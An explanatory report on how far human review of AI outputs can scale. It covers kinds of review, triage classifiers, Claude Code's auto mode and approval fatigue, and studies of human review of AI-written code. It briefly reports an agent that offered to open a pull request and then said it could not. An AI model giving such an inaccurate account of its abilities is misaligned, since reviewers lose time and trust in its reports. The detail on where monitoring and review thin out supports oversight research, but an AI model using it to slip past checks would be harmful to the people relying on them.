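# Human review of AI outputs: how much is possible and who does the work

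## What does reviewing AI output involve?

Human review of AI output means a person examines something an AI system has produced, such as an answer, an image, a piece of code or a decision on a benefit claim, and judges whether it is acceptable. AI companies, employers and governments use it as a safeguard because AI systems make mistakes and some people misuse them. But "review" covers several quite different jobs. For example, a company can truthfully say that people review its chatbot's answers even if contractors score only a small share of them weeks later and nobody reads the rest.

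### Five kinds of review

**Rating** is meant to improve a model. A rater scores an answer, compares it with another or writes a better one, and the company trains the model on the result. This happens too late to help the person who asked the question. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* divides the workforce into general workers, who do all kinds of labelling tasks through online platforms, and specialists such as doctors and lawyers, who judge material from their own field.

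**Approval** happens before an output takes effect, as when a caseworker signs a draft decision or a programmer accepts a change to a program. Nothing goes ahead without a person's consent, so approval can in principle stop every bad output, but every output has to wait for someone. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, considers supervision of a running system potentially the most consequential kind of oversight because the reviewer can still step in before any harm occurs (*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025).

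**Examining flagged outputs** means closely reviewing outputs that a user has reported or a classifier has marked. A classifier is a program that sorts outputs into categories such as harmful and harmless. If the classifier misses a problem and no user reports it, no reviewer sees it.

**Auditing** usually happens after the fact. An auditor, ideally someone who did not build the system, samples its outputs to find out how often the system goes wrong. The sampling method determines what the audit can show. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes grading coding sessions from May and June 2026, but only sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged. Such a sample can be used to compare two groups of flagged sessions, but not to calculate the rate of harm across all sessions.

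**Hearing appeals** means reviewing a decision again because the person it affects objects. People appeal against bans and refusals, but hardly ever because a system let a harmful answer through, so appeals mostly reveal decisions that were too strict.

### One chatbot answer

When someone asks a chatbot which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, the answer appears within seconds, too quickly for a person to approve it first. The user is normally the first human to read it. Software does check it, however. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, runs automated tools over prompts and answers and may warn the user or block the reply, according to its *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*.

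A classifier may flag a question that could come from either a worried parent or someone planning an attack. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that trained staff then read the flagged exchange alongside the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time, because automated systems can detect a warning sign without identifying the user's intent. The reviewers can dismiss the case, find a breach of the rules or pass it on for a more detailed review. A small number of cases go to a deeper investigation, and the company notifies the police when the danger to others looks imminent and credible. Users who lose their accounts can appeal to OpenAI.

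The same answer may also reach a rater through a separate process. Google has people, including employees of outside contractors, read a subset of conversations with its Gemini chatbot. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, these reviewers judge whether an answer was low-quality, inaccurate or harmful, and they suggest a better one. Google removes the link to the user's account before contractors see a conversation, and it keeps reviewed conversations for up to three years. Users can switch off a setting to keep future chats out of this work, but those chats are still subject to human safety review.

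Most AI answers are never reviewed. When one is, it may be months later, by an auditor who reads a thousand replies about household chemicals and counts how many contain a dangerous mistake.

### One code change

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a bug in an online shop's checkout page. The agent proposes a plan, edits files, runs commands and submits a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before it joins the main codebase. A person could approve the plan, each command, the finished change or all of them.

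For a long time, Claude Code asked its user before it ran a command or modified a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which users kept clicking "approve" but stopped paying close attention. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed. The comparison is only suggestive, because most of the commands were probably harmless and deserved approval, and a user may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach. Still, users have more reason to think about a plan than about the fortieth request to run a routine command.

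Since 14 August 2026, a classifier has decided by default whether to allow each action in new sessions on most of the tool's subscription plans. It blocks actions that look destructive or irreversible, and the agent then finds another way or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the tool goes back to asking a person for approval. The company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. At Adobe and the vehicle-software firm Nuro, two of the customers Anthropic describes, engineers review the finished pull request.

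Other people may also look at the checkout repair. A security scanner may flag a line that handles card numbers, and a specialist then reads it. An auditor may include the change in a sample of last year's code. If a reviewer rejects the pull request, the programmer who submitted it can dispute the decision with whoever maintains the code.

### In the loop and on the loop

Debates about AI oversight use two phrases that were already applied to robotic weapons. With a *human in the loop*, the system acts only when a person gives the command. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can override it. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) defines both, along with "out of the loop" for weapons that need no human input at all. *We need to keep humans in the loop when robots fight wars*, an article in The Conversation, illustrates the difference between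 the first two with American air-defence systems. The Patriot selects a target but fires only if someone presses a button. The Phalanx, once switched on, can fire unless someone presses a button to abort.

The Spanish government's data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), applies the phrases to civilian life. An official is in the loop if they check and sign each benefit decision an AI system drafts. An analyst is on the loop if they watch a fraud-detection system as it runs and step in when something looks wrong. The portal adds "human in command" for the people who decide what a system may do, audit its results and can suspend it.

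Both "in the loop" and "on the loop" can overstate how much control a person has. Human Rights Watch counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because the supervision was so limited, and it cited a defence system against rockets and mortars whose operator had half a second to overrule it. Review can become a formality for other reasons too. Poland's employment service used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups. Its advisers were formally in the loop, with the authority to change the result, but the EDPS judged that they couldn't supervise the algorithm meaningfully because of heavy workloads, poor training and, in some offices, managers who discouraged or forbade changes.

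Programmers had begun to move from being in the loop to being on the loop before Anthropic changed its default. New users of Claude Code let the agent proceed without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose with experience, according to The Decoder's report on an Anthropic study. Experienced users also interrupted more often when something seemed off, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. They were on the loop while the agent worked. A programmer who then reads the whole pull request before merging it is back in the loop for the result.

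### From human ratings to AI feedback

AI systems already do some of the rating that people once did, a change that the other kinds of review now face. Researchers first developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences as the training signal, for simulated robots and Atari games. In March 2022 a team at OpenAI applied it to a general-purpose language model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team hired 40 contractors through a screening test. The contractors wrote example answers, which became part of a training set of about 13,000 prompts, and then ranked alternative outputs for about 33,000 prompts. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, a second AI system that predicts which output the contractors would prefer. Finally, the team trained the language model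 on 31,000 prompts without human labels, using the reward model to score its outputs.

Contractors preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times its size. The last step matters most for the question of scale, because in that step a program that imitated the judgements of a few dozen people rated the answers in place of human readers. The program had learned that particular group's preferences, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged.

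In December 2022, Anthropic reduced the human role further. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own harmful answers, and a model then chooses the less harmful of two answers according to a written principle. About ten such principles replaced human labels for harmlessness, which usually numbered in the tens of thousands. People still rated helpfulness, wrote many of the prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour, and compared the finished models. They judged the new method at least as good as training on human labels for harm. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new edition of Claude's "constitution", the document that sets out its intended values. Anthropic said Claude was by then using the constitution to produce many kinds of training material, including rankings of possible responses for training later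 versions.

Many developers now give the AI judge a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. The judge scores each criterion, and the reward is the weighted sum of the scores. For the question about household cleaners, naming the toxic gas might carry a weight of 3 and advice to open a window a weight of 1, so an answer that did only the first would earn 3 points out of 4. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, still call human feedback the dominant approach to aligning models with human preferences. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers can train on the result of that check. Elsewhere, preference ratings and rubrics are the two main sources of feedback, according to *JudgmentBench* (2026). *JudgmentBench* also describes a common assumption in this work, that rubrics generated from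 reference answers are about as informative as those that experts write. If that is true, even writing the criteria takes little expert time.

### Coverage, depth and review capacity

A small example shows what limits the human side. An AI system produces 100 outputs a day, and one reviewer has five hours to spend on them. *Coverage* is the share of outputs that receive any review. *Depth* is how thoroughly the reviewer examines each one, here measured in time. *Review capacity* is the number of reviewer hours available in a period at the depth required. They are tied together:

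coverage = reviewer hours ÷ (number of outputs × hours per output)

A reviewer with five hours a day and 100 outputs to check could spend fifteen minutes on each of 20 outputs, covering 20% of them, or three minutes on each of the 100, covering all of them at a fifth of the depth. A company could report either as five hours of human review a day.

Suppose 10 of the 100 outputs contain a serious error. A random sample of 20 would include two of them on average. *Triage*, which means choosing what people will see, usually by estimated risk, can do better. If a classifier picks the 20 outputs it rates riskiest, they might include seven of the ten errors, though the reviewer may not recognise them all. The other three errors remain among the 80 unread outputs. An auditor who draws ten of those 80 at random will find no errors about two times in three, and could easily conclude that the triage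 had caught every error.

Then output grows to 1,000 a day. In the same five hours, the reviewer can check 2% of it at the original depth or spend 18 seconds on each output. To keep coverage at 20% and depth at fifteen minutes, the company needs 50 hours of review a day, or ten such reviewers. It can instead rely more on triage, or have part of the output read by an automated reviewer, an AI system that examines the output of another system or of a person. In both cases it has to trust a program about the outputs that no person reads. Real systems produce far more than 1,000 outputs a day, so the question is whether review can grow along with output at all, and whose time it would take. The work could fall to contractors paid by the task, engineers and civil servants with other work to do, volunteers, or the users themselves.

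## How many people would it take to read everything?

The limit on one reviewer with five hours a day applies just as well to a whole company. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes it as a condition:

V × L ≤ C

The coverage ratio is the reviewer time available divided by the time needed to review every output. It equals C/(VL), where C is the reviewer time available in a period, V is the number of outputs that need review in that period, and L is the reviewer time each one takes. A reviewer who has five hours for 100 outputs, at fifteen minutes each, has a coverage ratio of 0.2.

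When the ratio falls below one, reviewers must skip outputs or hurry. Naito cites research on patent examiners that offers some evidence of what hurrying does. Examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours per application searched less and granted more patents, which were less valid on average. Naito still describes the condition as an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions. The arithmetic is not in dispute, but nobody has measured how quickly review quality falls once the load exceeds reviewers' capacity.

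An overloaded organisation that counts only the errors its reviewers find may not notice that they are catching a smaller share. Suppose a tenth of 1,000 outputs contain errors and reviewers catch 80% of those, finding 80 and missing 20. If output quadruples at the same error rate and the hurried reviewers catch only 20%, they still find 80 errors but miss 320.

### How many messages there are

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a paper by OpenAI's economists, reports that people on ChatGPT's consumer plans sent 2.627 billion messages a day in June 2025, up from 451 million a year earlier. The last daily total OpenAI appears to have released is from August 2025, when it said messages had passed three billion a day. CNBC reported that figure, which also covers business and education plans, and Slashdot's *ChatGPT Nears 700 Million Weekly Users, Up 4x From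 Last Year* quoted it.

Today's number is almost certainly higher. Schwartz reported in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (2026) that ChatGPT had reached 1.2 billion weekly users by November 2026. In July 2025, 700 million users sent 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. At the same rate, 1.2 billion users would send about 4.4 billion messages a day. But the rate may have changed. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up, though a large number of new users would lower the average.

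A second estimate starts from Google's search volume. OpenAI puts ChatGPT's search-like queries at about a fifth of that volume, and TechRadar's *Google should be worried* put it at 14 billion searches a day. A fifth of that is 2.8 billion, which is more than the whole consumer count of June 2025 even though it leaves out writing and programming requests that don't trigger a web search. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* points out that OpenAI has not explained how it made the comparison, so the estimate is rough.

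One chatbot's text is only part of what AI systems produce. ChatGPT also makes 1.5 billion images a week, according to 新浪网's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a report on the Chinese portal Sina. Other companies' software uses Google's models through an interface that handles nearly 32 billion tokens (fragments of text, each roughly three quarters of a word) a minute, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). Keeping up with that traffic would take 100 million people reading 240 words a minute, day and night, though some of it is probably text that customers send in.

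### Reading every answer

A round 2.5 billion messages a day, close to the exact count for mid-2025, makes a convenient and probably low starting point. Each message normally gets one answer. Suppose a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each:

2.5 billion × 30 seconds ≈ 20.8 million hours a day

If a reviewer manages six productive hours in an eight-hour shift, the company needs about 3.5 million reviewers on duty every day of the year. If each works 230 days a year, it would have to employ about 5.5 million people. At $15 an hour for eight paid hours, their wages would total about $150 billion a year, before the cost of managers, offices and training. Actual pay depends heavily on the country and the employer. Maginative's *ChatGPT Nears 700 Million Weekly Users* put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at $12–13 billion in August 2025, about a twelfth of those wages.

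Reading one answer would cost only about 17 cents. Reading all of them would cost around $220 a year for each of the 700 million people who then used ChatGPT every week. A bank or a hospital could easily pay 17 cents to have someone glance at an important answer, but a company that gives most of its answers away free could not.

Thirty seconds is also very little time. A reviewer reading 240 words a minute can read only 120 words in that time, including the question. Naito divides the time per output into three tasks: working out what kind of statement the output makes, judging it by the right standard, and acting on the judgement. A reviewer who checks a medical claim against a reference and writes up the problem could easily need three minutes. At that rate, reading everything would take 21 million people on duty. A large code change can take far longer to review.

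The company could instead reduce V, since few people would want a reviewer to check every request to shorten an email. Chatterji and colleagues found that about two thirds of writing requests asked ChatGPT to modify text the user had supplied. Only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, where a bad answer might hurt someone vulnerable. But reading just those, at 30 seconds each, would still take about 66,000 people a day. A program would also have to pick them out first, and reviewers would miss any dangerous answers in conversations about other topics, such as cooking.

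### Hiring against growth

Even a company that met the condition today would have trouble meeting it next year. Naito models the load as growing by a fixed percentage each year while review capacity grows by a fixed amount. Compound growth overtakes linear growth sooner or later, however large the initial margin. If capacity stays flat after a one-off expansion, multiplying it by k delays the overload by

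ln k ÷ ln(1 + g) years,

where g is the annual growth rate of the load. At 30% growth, doubling the number of reviewers buys 2.6 years, and permanently removing 95% of the load buys 11.4. ChatGPT's consumer messages grew almost sixfold between June 2024 and June 2025. At that pace, doubling the reviewers would have bought less than five months.

Naito concludes that institutions should slow the flow of material into review, for example by limiting how many submissions each person can make. This approach suits patent offices, courts and journals, where anyone can submit and an accountable person has to decide. No patent office can train examiners fast enough to match a surge like the one in December 2025, when the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before. The trade press linked that surge to AI-assisted drafting.

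The argument is weaker for a commercial chatbot. Review capacity can also grow by a percentage, and Naito's model has no overload if capacity grows as fast as the load. A company that set aside a fixed sum per message could in principle hold coverage steady at any scale, because its review budget would rise with use. The harder problem is the size of that sum, 17 cents per message. The growth rate also matters, mostly because the company would have had to recruit and train almost six times as many reviewers within a year.

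### What a random sample can show

Nobody has to read everything to learn how often a system goes wrong. Suppose 5% of answers contain a factual error and an auditor wants to estimate that rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. The margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the error rate and n the number of answers in the sample. About 1,800 randomly chosen answers are enough. At 30 seconds each they take one reviewer less than three days. At fifteen minutes each, they take 76 days, which is still a job for a small team.

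The auditor needs the same sample size however many answers there are in total, as long as the sample is random and small compared with the whole. A sample of 1,800 works as well for 2.5 billion answers as for 2.5 million. The auditor needs more answers to make a separate estimate for each part of the whole. OpenAI sorts messages into 53 categories of use in its adoption research, and an equally precise estimate for each would take about 97,000 answers in total, or 134 days of one reviewer's time. Separate estimates for each language would multiply the number again, and over half of ChatGPT's active users now write mainly in a language other than English.

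Finding rare harms takes much larger samples. If a harm occurs once in 100,000 outputs, the chance that a random sample of n contains none is (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% at about 300,000 outputs, so an auditor needs that many for a 95% chance of including at least one case. Dividing three by the rate gives the same estimate, a shortcut statisticians call the "rule of three". Reading the sample at 30 seconds an item takes 2,500 hours and costs about $50,000 at the wages above. A company could afford that every week, but it would need 417 reviewers to finish in a day, which matters if a new version of the model has just introduced the problem.

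The sample would also contain very little of the harm. If one output in 100,000 is harmful, a system with 2.5 billion outputs a day produces 25,000 harmful ones, and the auditor's 300,000 outputs would contain about three of them. If the auditor finds none, the company can be fairly confident the rate is below one in 100,000, which still allows nearly 25,000 cases a day. To measure the rate to within a fifth of its value, the auditor would need about 100 cases, which means reviewing nearly ten million outputs.

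Estimating an average takes far less reading than stopping particular harms. For an average, each output in the sample represents a vast number of unread ones, and it doesn't matter which ones those are. To stop a particular harm, someone has to find the output that contains it. Random reading finds harms only in proportion to coverage, so finding half of them would take half the full workforce, or 1.7 million people.

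The auditor also has to sample from the right outputs. Chatterji and colleagues took one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations and had language models classify them, so that no person saw the text. Seven people could have read the whole sample in a year at 30 seconds a message, so the reason to use a machine was privacy more than capacity. The team left out users who had opted out of model training, self-declared minors, deleted conversations and banned accounts. Those exclusions make sense in a study of ordinary use, but in an audit of harm they would remove many of the most important conversations, since companies ban accounts for misuse.

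### What triage adds

A classifier that reads everything can send reviewers to the outputs most likely to be harmful. Suppose it catches 90% of the harms that occur once in 100,000 outputs and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. On 2.5 billion outputs a day:

- 25,000 are harmful, of which the classifier flags 22,500 and misses 2,500.
- About 2,499,975,000 are harmless, of which it flags about 2.5 million.

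Fewer than 1% of the flagged outputs are harmful. Reviewers would dismiss about 111 false alarms for every harmful output they found, even though the classifier judges 99.9% of harmless outputs correctly. Harmless outputs outnumber harmful ones by almost 100,000 to one, so the 0.1% that are wrongly flagged still far outnumber the harmful outputs the classifier catches.

Triage still finds far more harmful outputs than random reading. The flagged outputs include about 22,500 harmful ones, while a random sample of the same size would contain about 25. Reviewing the flags at 30 seconds each would take about 3,500 people a day, but they deserve more time because the reviewer has to read the surrounding conversation and decide what the user meant. At five minutes each, the company would need 35,000 people on duty and about $1.5 billion a year, roughly a hundredth of the cost of reading everything.

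Triage looks even better if reviewers make mistakes. Suppose they recognise 80% of the harmful outputs they read. Reading everything would then catch 20,000 harmful outputs a day and reading only the flagged ones would catch 18,000, so the other 3.4 million reviewers would add 2,000. In practice, reviewers who read only the flagged outputs might well do better than those skimming everything, because they would have ten times as long for each one.

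A company could also block every flagged output automatically, without reviewers, but it would then block 2.5 million harmless answers a day. Or it could use a second classifier to recheck the flagged outputs. If that classifier kept 90% of the real flags and threw out 95% of the false ones, about 14% of the remaining flags would be real, and 2,000 reviewers could handle them. The two classifiers together would miss 19% of harmful outputs, up from 10% with the first alone. These figures also assume that the second classifier can recognise the first one's false alarms, and two similar models may well make the same mistakes.

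Someone should also check the outputs the first classifier didn't flag. Its 2,500 misses are among almost 2.5 billion unflagged outputs, or about one in a million, so an auditor would need to read three million of them for a 95% chance of finding at least one miss. That is ten times the sample needed before the classifier was applied, and the sample would have to grow as the classifier improved and its misses became rarer.

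### Which assumptions matter most

The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row. The starting case is 2.5 billion outputs, 30 seconds for an ordinary output and five minutes for a flagged one.

| Assumption | People on duty to read everything | People on duty to read the flags | Flags that are real | Harms not flagged per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3.5 million | 35,000 | 0.9% | 2,500 |
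| 4.4 billion outputs a day | 6.1 million | 62,000 | 0.9% | 4,400 |
| Twice the time per item | 6.9 million | 70,000 | 0.9% | 2,500 |
| Harm occurs once in 10,000 | 3.5 million | 38,000 | 8.3% | 25,000 |
| Classifier catches 99% of harms | 3.5 million | 35,000 | 1.0% | 250 |
| Classifier wrongly flags 0.01% | 3.5 million | 3,800 | 8.3% | 2,500 |
| Stricter classifier: catches 70%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 3.5 million | 3,700 | 6.5% | 7,500 |

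The number of people needed to read everything is the daily volume of outputs multiplied by the time spent on each, divided by the length of the productive day. No plausible values would make that number small enough for a company to hire. Even at five seconds an answer, barely enough to read a sentence or two, it would take almost 600,000 people.

With triage, the workload depends mostly on the false-flag rate. Cutting it from 0.1% to 0.01% removes nine tenths of the reviewers' work without missing any more harms. The catch rate barely affects staffing, because correct flags are such a small share of all flags, but it determines how many harms reviewers never see.

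Engineers can rarely improve one of these rates without worsening the other. A classifier typically scores each output and flags those above a threshold the company chooses. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but more misses, as in the last row. Compared with the starting case, that company saves about $1.4 billion a year in wages but misses another 5,000 harmful outputs a day, so it saves about $750 for each additional miss. Few companies would pay $750 to have a reviewer see a rude remark, but that seems a low price for having one see usable help with a poison.

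## How much AI-written code do people still review?

Software is the best-measured case of people reviewing AI output. GitHub, the most widely used site for storing and sharing code, records who reviewed each proposed change (called a pull request), when they responded, what they wrote and whether the change was merged into the main codebase. Researchers can therefore measure fairly well what share of changes people review. GitHub doesn't record how long anyone spent reading, so researchers have to infer how thorough the reviews were from comments and delays.

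The most detailed evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company, which is anonymous in the paper, sells customer-support software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months, and the company paid for coding tools without limiting their use. It reached the goal in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

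### How much of the increase came from AI

He and his colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among co-workers whose AI use stayed the same. Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design, "staggered" because developers started at different times. A simple comparison of users with non-users would have exaggerated the effect, because early adopters were submitting far more pull requests than their co-workers even before they used AI.

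Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after starting to use AI, while colleagues whose habits haven't changed go from 20 to 22. The developer's output grew by a factor of 1.5 and theirs by 1.1, so the estimated effect of AI is 1.5 ÷ 1.1, a gain of about 36%. The researchers made this comparison for 564 developers at once by fitting the equation

log(y) = a + m + βA + error

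where y is the number of pull requests a developer submits in a month, a is that developer's usual level, m captures anything that affected everyone in that month, and A is 1 if the developer used AI that month and 0 otherwise. AI use then multiplies output by e^β. The estimate for β was 0.20, a gain of about 22%. A fuller version of the model separates an immediate jump of about 12% from a gain that builds up with use. By April 2026 the two together came to about 46%.

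The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Nobody assigned the tools at random, and by early 2026 few non-users remained for comparison. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, gave average gains of 14% and 18%, but neither was statistically significant at the 5% level.

He and colleagues also cannot tell from this design what caused the changes in review, because everyone at the company got automated reviewers at about the same time, whether or not they used AI themselves. The researchers report only company-wide trends for those changes.

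### What happened to human review

Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 volume, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the amount of code to read per reviewer increased by more than the number of pull requests did.

The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer, the best available sign of a review's depth, fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that a person approved without writing anything stayed at around half. Automated reviews rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84%, overtaking human review within months of the announcement.

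Those percentages apply to a much larger total by the end, so the table starts from 100 pull requests and scales the counts with the growth in volume. The second column puts silent approvals at 47% so that the categories add up.

| | Before the target | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved silently | 50 | 146 |
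| No human review | 11 | 99 |

The number of pull requests that people reviewed more than doubled, but the number that received no human review rose to about nine times its earlier level. The median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled. Reviewers apparently had little spare capacity for the kind of review that produces comments, so most of the additional reviews were approvals without comments.

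Reviewers with twice as many changes to check, most of them longer, would have needed far more time to read as carefully as before, but the average developer was active on only about one more day a month. An approval without comments may still follow a careful reading, since a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has little to write. An automated reviewer may also have pointed out the obvious problems before a person looked at the pull request.

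Reviewers do not seem to have checked code less carefully because an AI wrote it. He and colleagues compared AI-labelled pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-labelled ones were just as likely to get a human review, received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. The decline in human review coverage came from a change in how the whole company worked. Late in the study, the company began to approve some pull requests automatically after an AI review.

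That change also hid delays in careful review. In 2025, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests came to take 66 hours or more from first commit to merging, and this figure improved in early 2026. Among pull requests that received written human comments, the equivalent figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. The overall figure improved because the company was sending fewer changes through careful review, not because that review had become faster.

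### Whether the code got worse

If reviewers had been catching many serious errors, a cut in review on this scale should have let more of them through. He and his colleagues found hardly any sign of this. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly. Reverts per developer rose by a factor of about 1.4 at the level of AI use in April 2026, but pull requests of all kinds rose by a factor of 1.8. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which the researchers regard as essentially flat.

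The researchers also checked whether developers had to repair their AI-written code soon after merging it. Within a week of an AI-labelled pull request, the developer was about five percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in the same repository. But the developer was also about five points more likely to submit a new feature, which suggests that the extra fixes reflected a busy period more than faulty code. After the researchers adjusted for this, the difference in bug fixes was 0.3 points, indistinguishable from zero.

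This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but much weaker evidence that the lost review was unnecessary, because each measure leaves out a lot. The merge rate measures how many changes pass review, so it cannot show whether more lenient review is letting bad ones pass. Reverts miss faults that nobody notices, and many developers would patch a fault rather than undo the whole change. The test for follow-up fixes counts only those by the same author, within two weeks at most, and the researchers could not see whether a fix touched the same files. They had no records of outages, security holes or customer complaints. None of these figures would capture code that works today but is hard to change next year.

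Programmers use review to find faults, but also to learn how a colleague's part of the system works and why it was built that way. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, classified the opening comments of review conversations on GitHub. They found that 31% of people's comments on human-written code were attempts to understand it, compared with 17% of people's comments on AI-written code. More than 95% of AI reviewers' comments proposed an improvement or pointed out a defect. A company that replaces human reviewers with automated ones could keep its error rate steady while fewer of its engineers understand the code, and it might not find out until something breaks.

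The company is also unusual in that it had generous budgets, many new repositories and a public target that rewarded merging. He and colleagues treat the productivity gain as an upper limit for other firms, and the pressure on reviewers may be unusual too.

### AI pull requests in public projects

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 AI-authored pull requests in fairly popular public GitHub projects. They found no recorded review for 61%. AI alone reviewed another 23%, and a person visibly took part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

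Duma and colleagues also looked at a smaller set of projects from which they had both AI-written and human-written pull requests. In those projects, people visibly took part in 30.1% of the AI-written pull requests and 30.8% of the human-written ones. The low overall figure therefore probably has less to do with AI authorship than with the projects where agents are most active, some of which may never have had much review.

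About 26% of people's comments on AI-written pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as a command to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. A project that counted every human comment as oversight would include many of these instructions.

Duma and colleagues did not count a silent approval as a review, because they could not tell whether anyone had read the code. By that rule, the share of pull requests reviewed by humans at the company He and colleagues studied would have ended at 21% instead of 68%. The 21% figure is below the 30% in the mixed public projects.

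Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found the opposite trend in review coverage in another collection of public projects. The share of merged AI-written pull requests that had no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to roughly 14% by early 2026, about the same as for human-written ones. Developers may have merged agents' work without review while it was a novelty, then started applying their usual review rules to it.

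Agarwal and colleagues found that AI-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if the developer who set the agent to work counts as a reviewer, and less if that developer counts as the author. In 40.1% of the AI-written cases, that developer was the only person who examined the code. The comparable figure for human-written code was 21.5%. The developer's review has some value, because they didn't write the code and know what it was meant to do, but they also want the change accepted.

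Across these studies, the share of AI-written pull requests with human review ranges from 16% to about 86%. Some of this variation comes from differences in projects and dates, but a good part comes from how the studies define review. A claim that people review a company's AI-written code means little unless it is clear whether silent approvals count as review and whether the person who prompted the agent counts as a reviewer.

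Zhong and colleagues studied 278,790 code review conversations, each attached to a block of changed code, in 300 GitHub projects between 2022 and November 2025. AI reviewers started 55.7% of them. The researchers chose only projects in which AI had reviewed at least 100 pull requests, so the share shows how prominent AI reviewers become where teams adopt them, not how common they are across GitHub.

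Nobody replied to the AI reviewer's first comment in 85% to 87% of the conversations it started. Some developers acted on the comment anyway. When an AI had reviewed human-written code, a related code change followed directly in about a quarter of cases, compared with 47.6% when a person had reviewed it. A high rate of automated review coverage therefore doesn't show that anyone considered the comments.

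When people reviewed AI-written code, their conversations were 11.8% longer than those about human-written code. In one conversation, a reviewer asked an agent to split a change in two. The agent offered to open a second pull request, but when the reviewer asked where it was, the agent replied that it could not create pull requests. The exchange lasted 16 turns. Cases like this take up reviewers' time, and in open-source projects the reviewers are often unpaid maintainers. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) traces this burden largely to changes that arrive without a rationale, adequate testing or a responsible owner.

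### Reviewers who approve more as they go

Reviewers can become less demanding even when the share of code they review stays the same. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people over seven months in 2025. Each person had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier half of reviewers' records to 36.8% in the later half. Between the first and last tenth of reviewers' experience, comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review to 0.79. Response times also rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, probably more because of a growing backlog than slower reading.

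In the same projects, approval of AI-written code rose over the first half of 2025 while approval of human-written code fell, so reviewers do not seem to have become more lenient overall. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a follow-up that also uses these data, reports no clear trend in approval of human-written code, which weakens the contrast slightly but does not remove it.

Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most. That argument is not very strong, because reviewers have to explain requests for changes but not approvals, so comments would fall as approvals rose even if everyone read just as carefully. The agents may also have improved, since all four main ones received updates during 2025. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no measure of code quality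 over time. Without one, they cannot tell whether reviewers became complacent or had good reason to trust the agents more.

Agarwal and colleagues present their finding as the opposite of this one, but both could be true. A project can start requiring human review of every AI-written change while its reviewers approve those changes more and more readily.

### Approving an agent's actions one by one

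Users who approve an agent's actions as it works face many more decisions than reviewers who see only the finished pull request. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that a typical session has about four turns. Each user instruction sets off around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. That makes roughly 40 actions a session. Not all of them need permission under the step-by-step setting, but Anthropic says the requests still add up to dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day.

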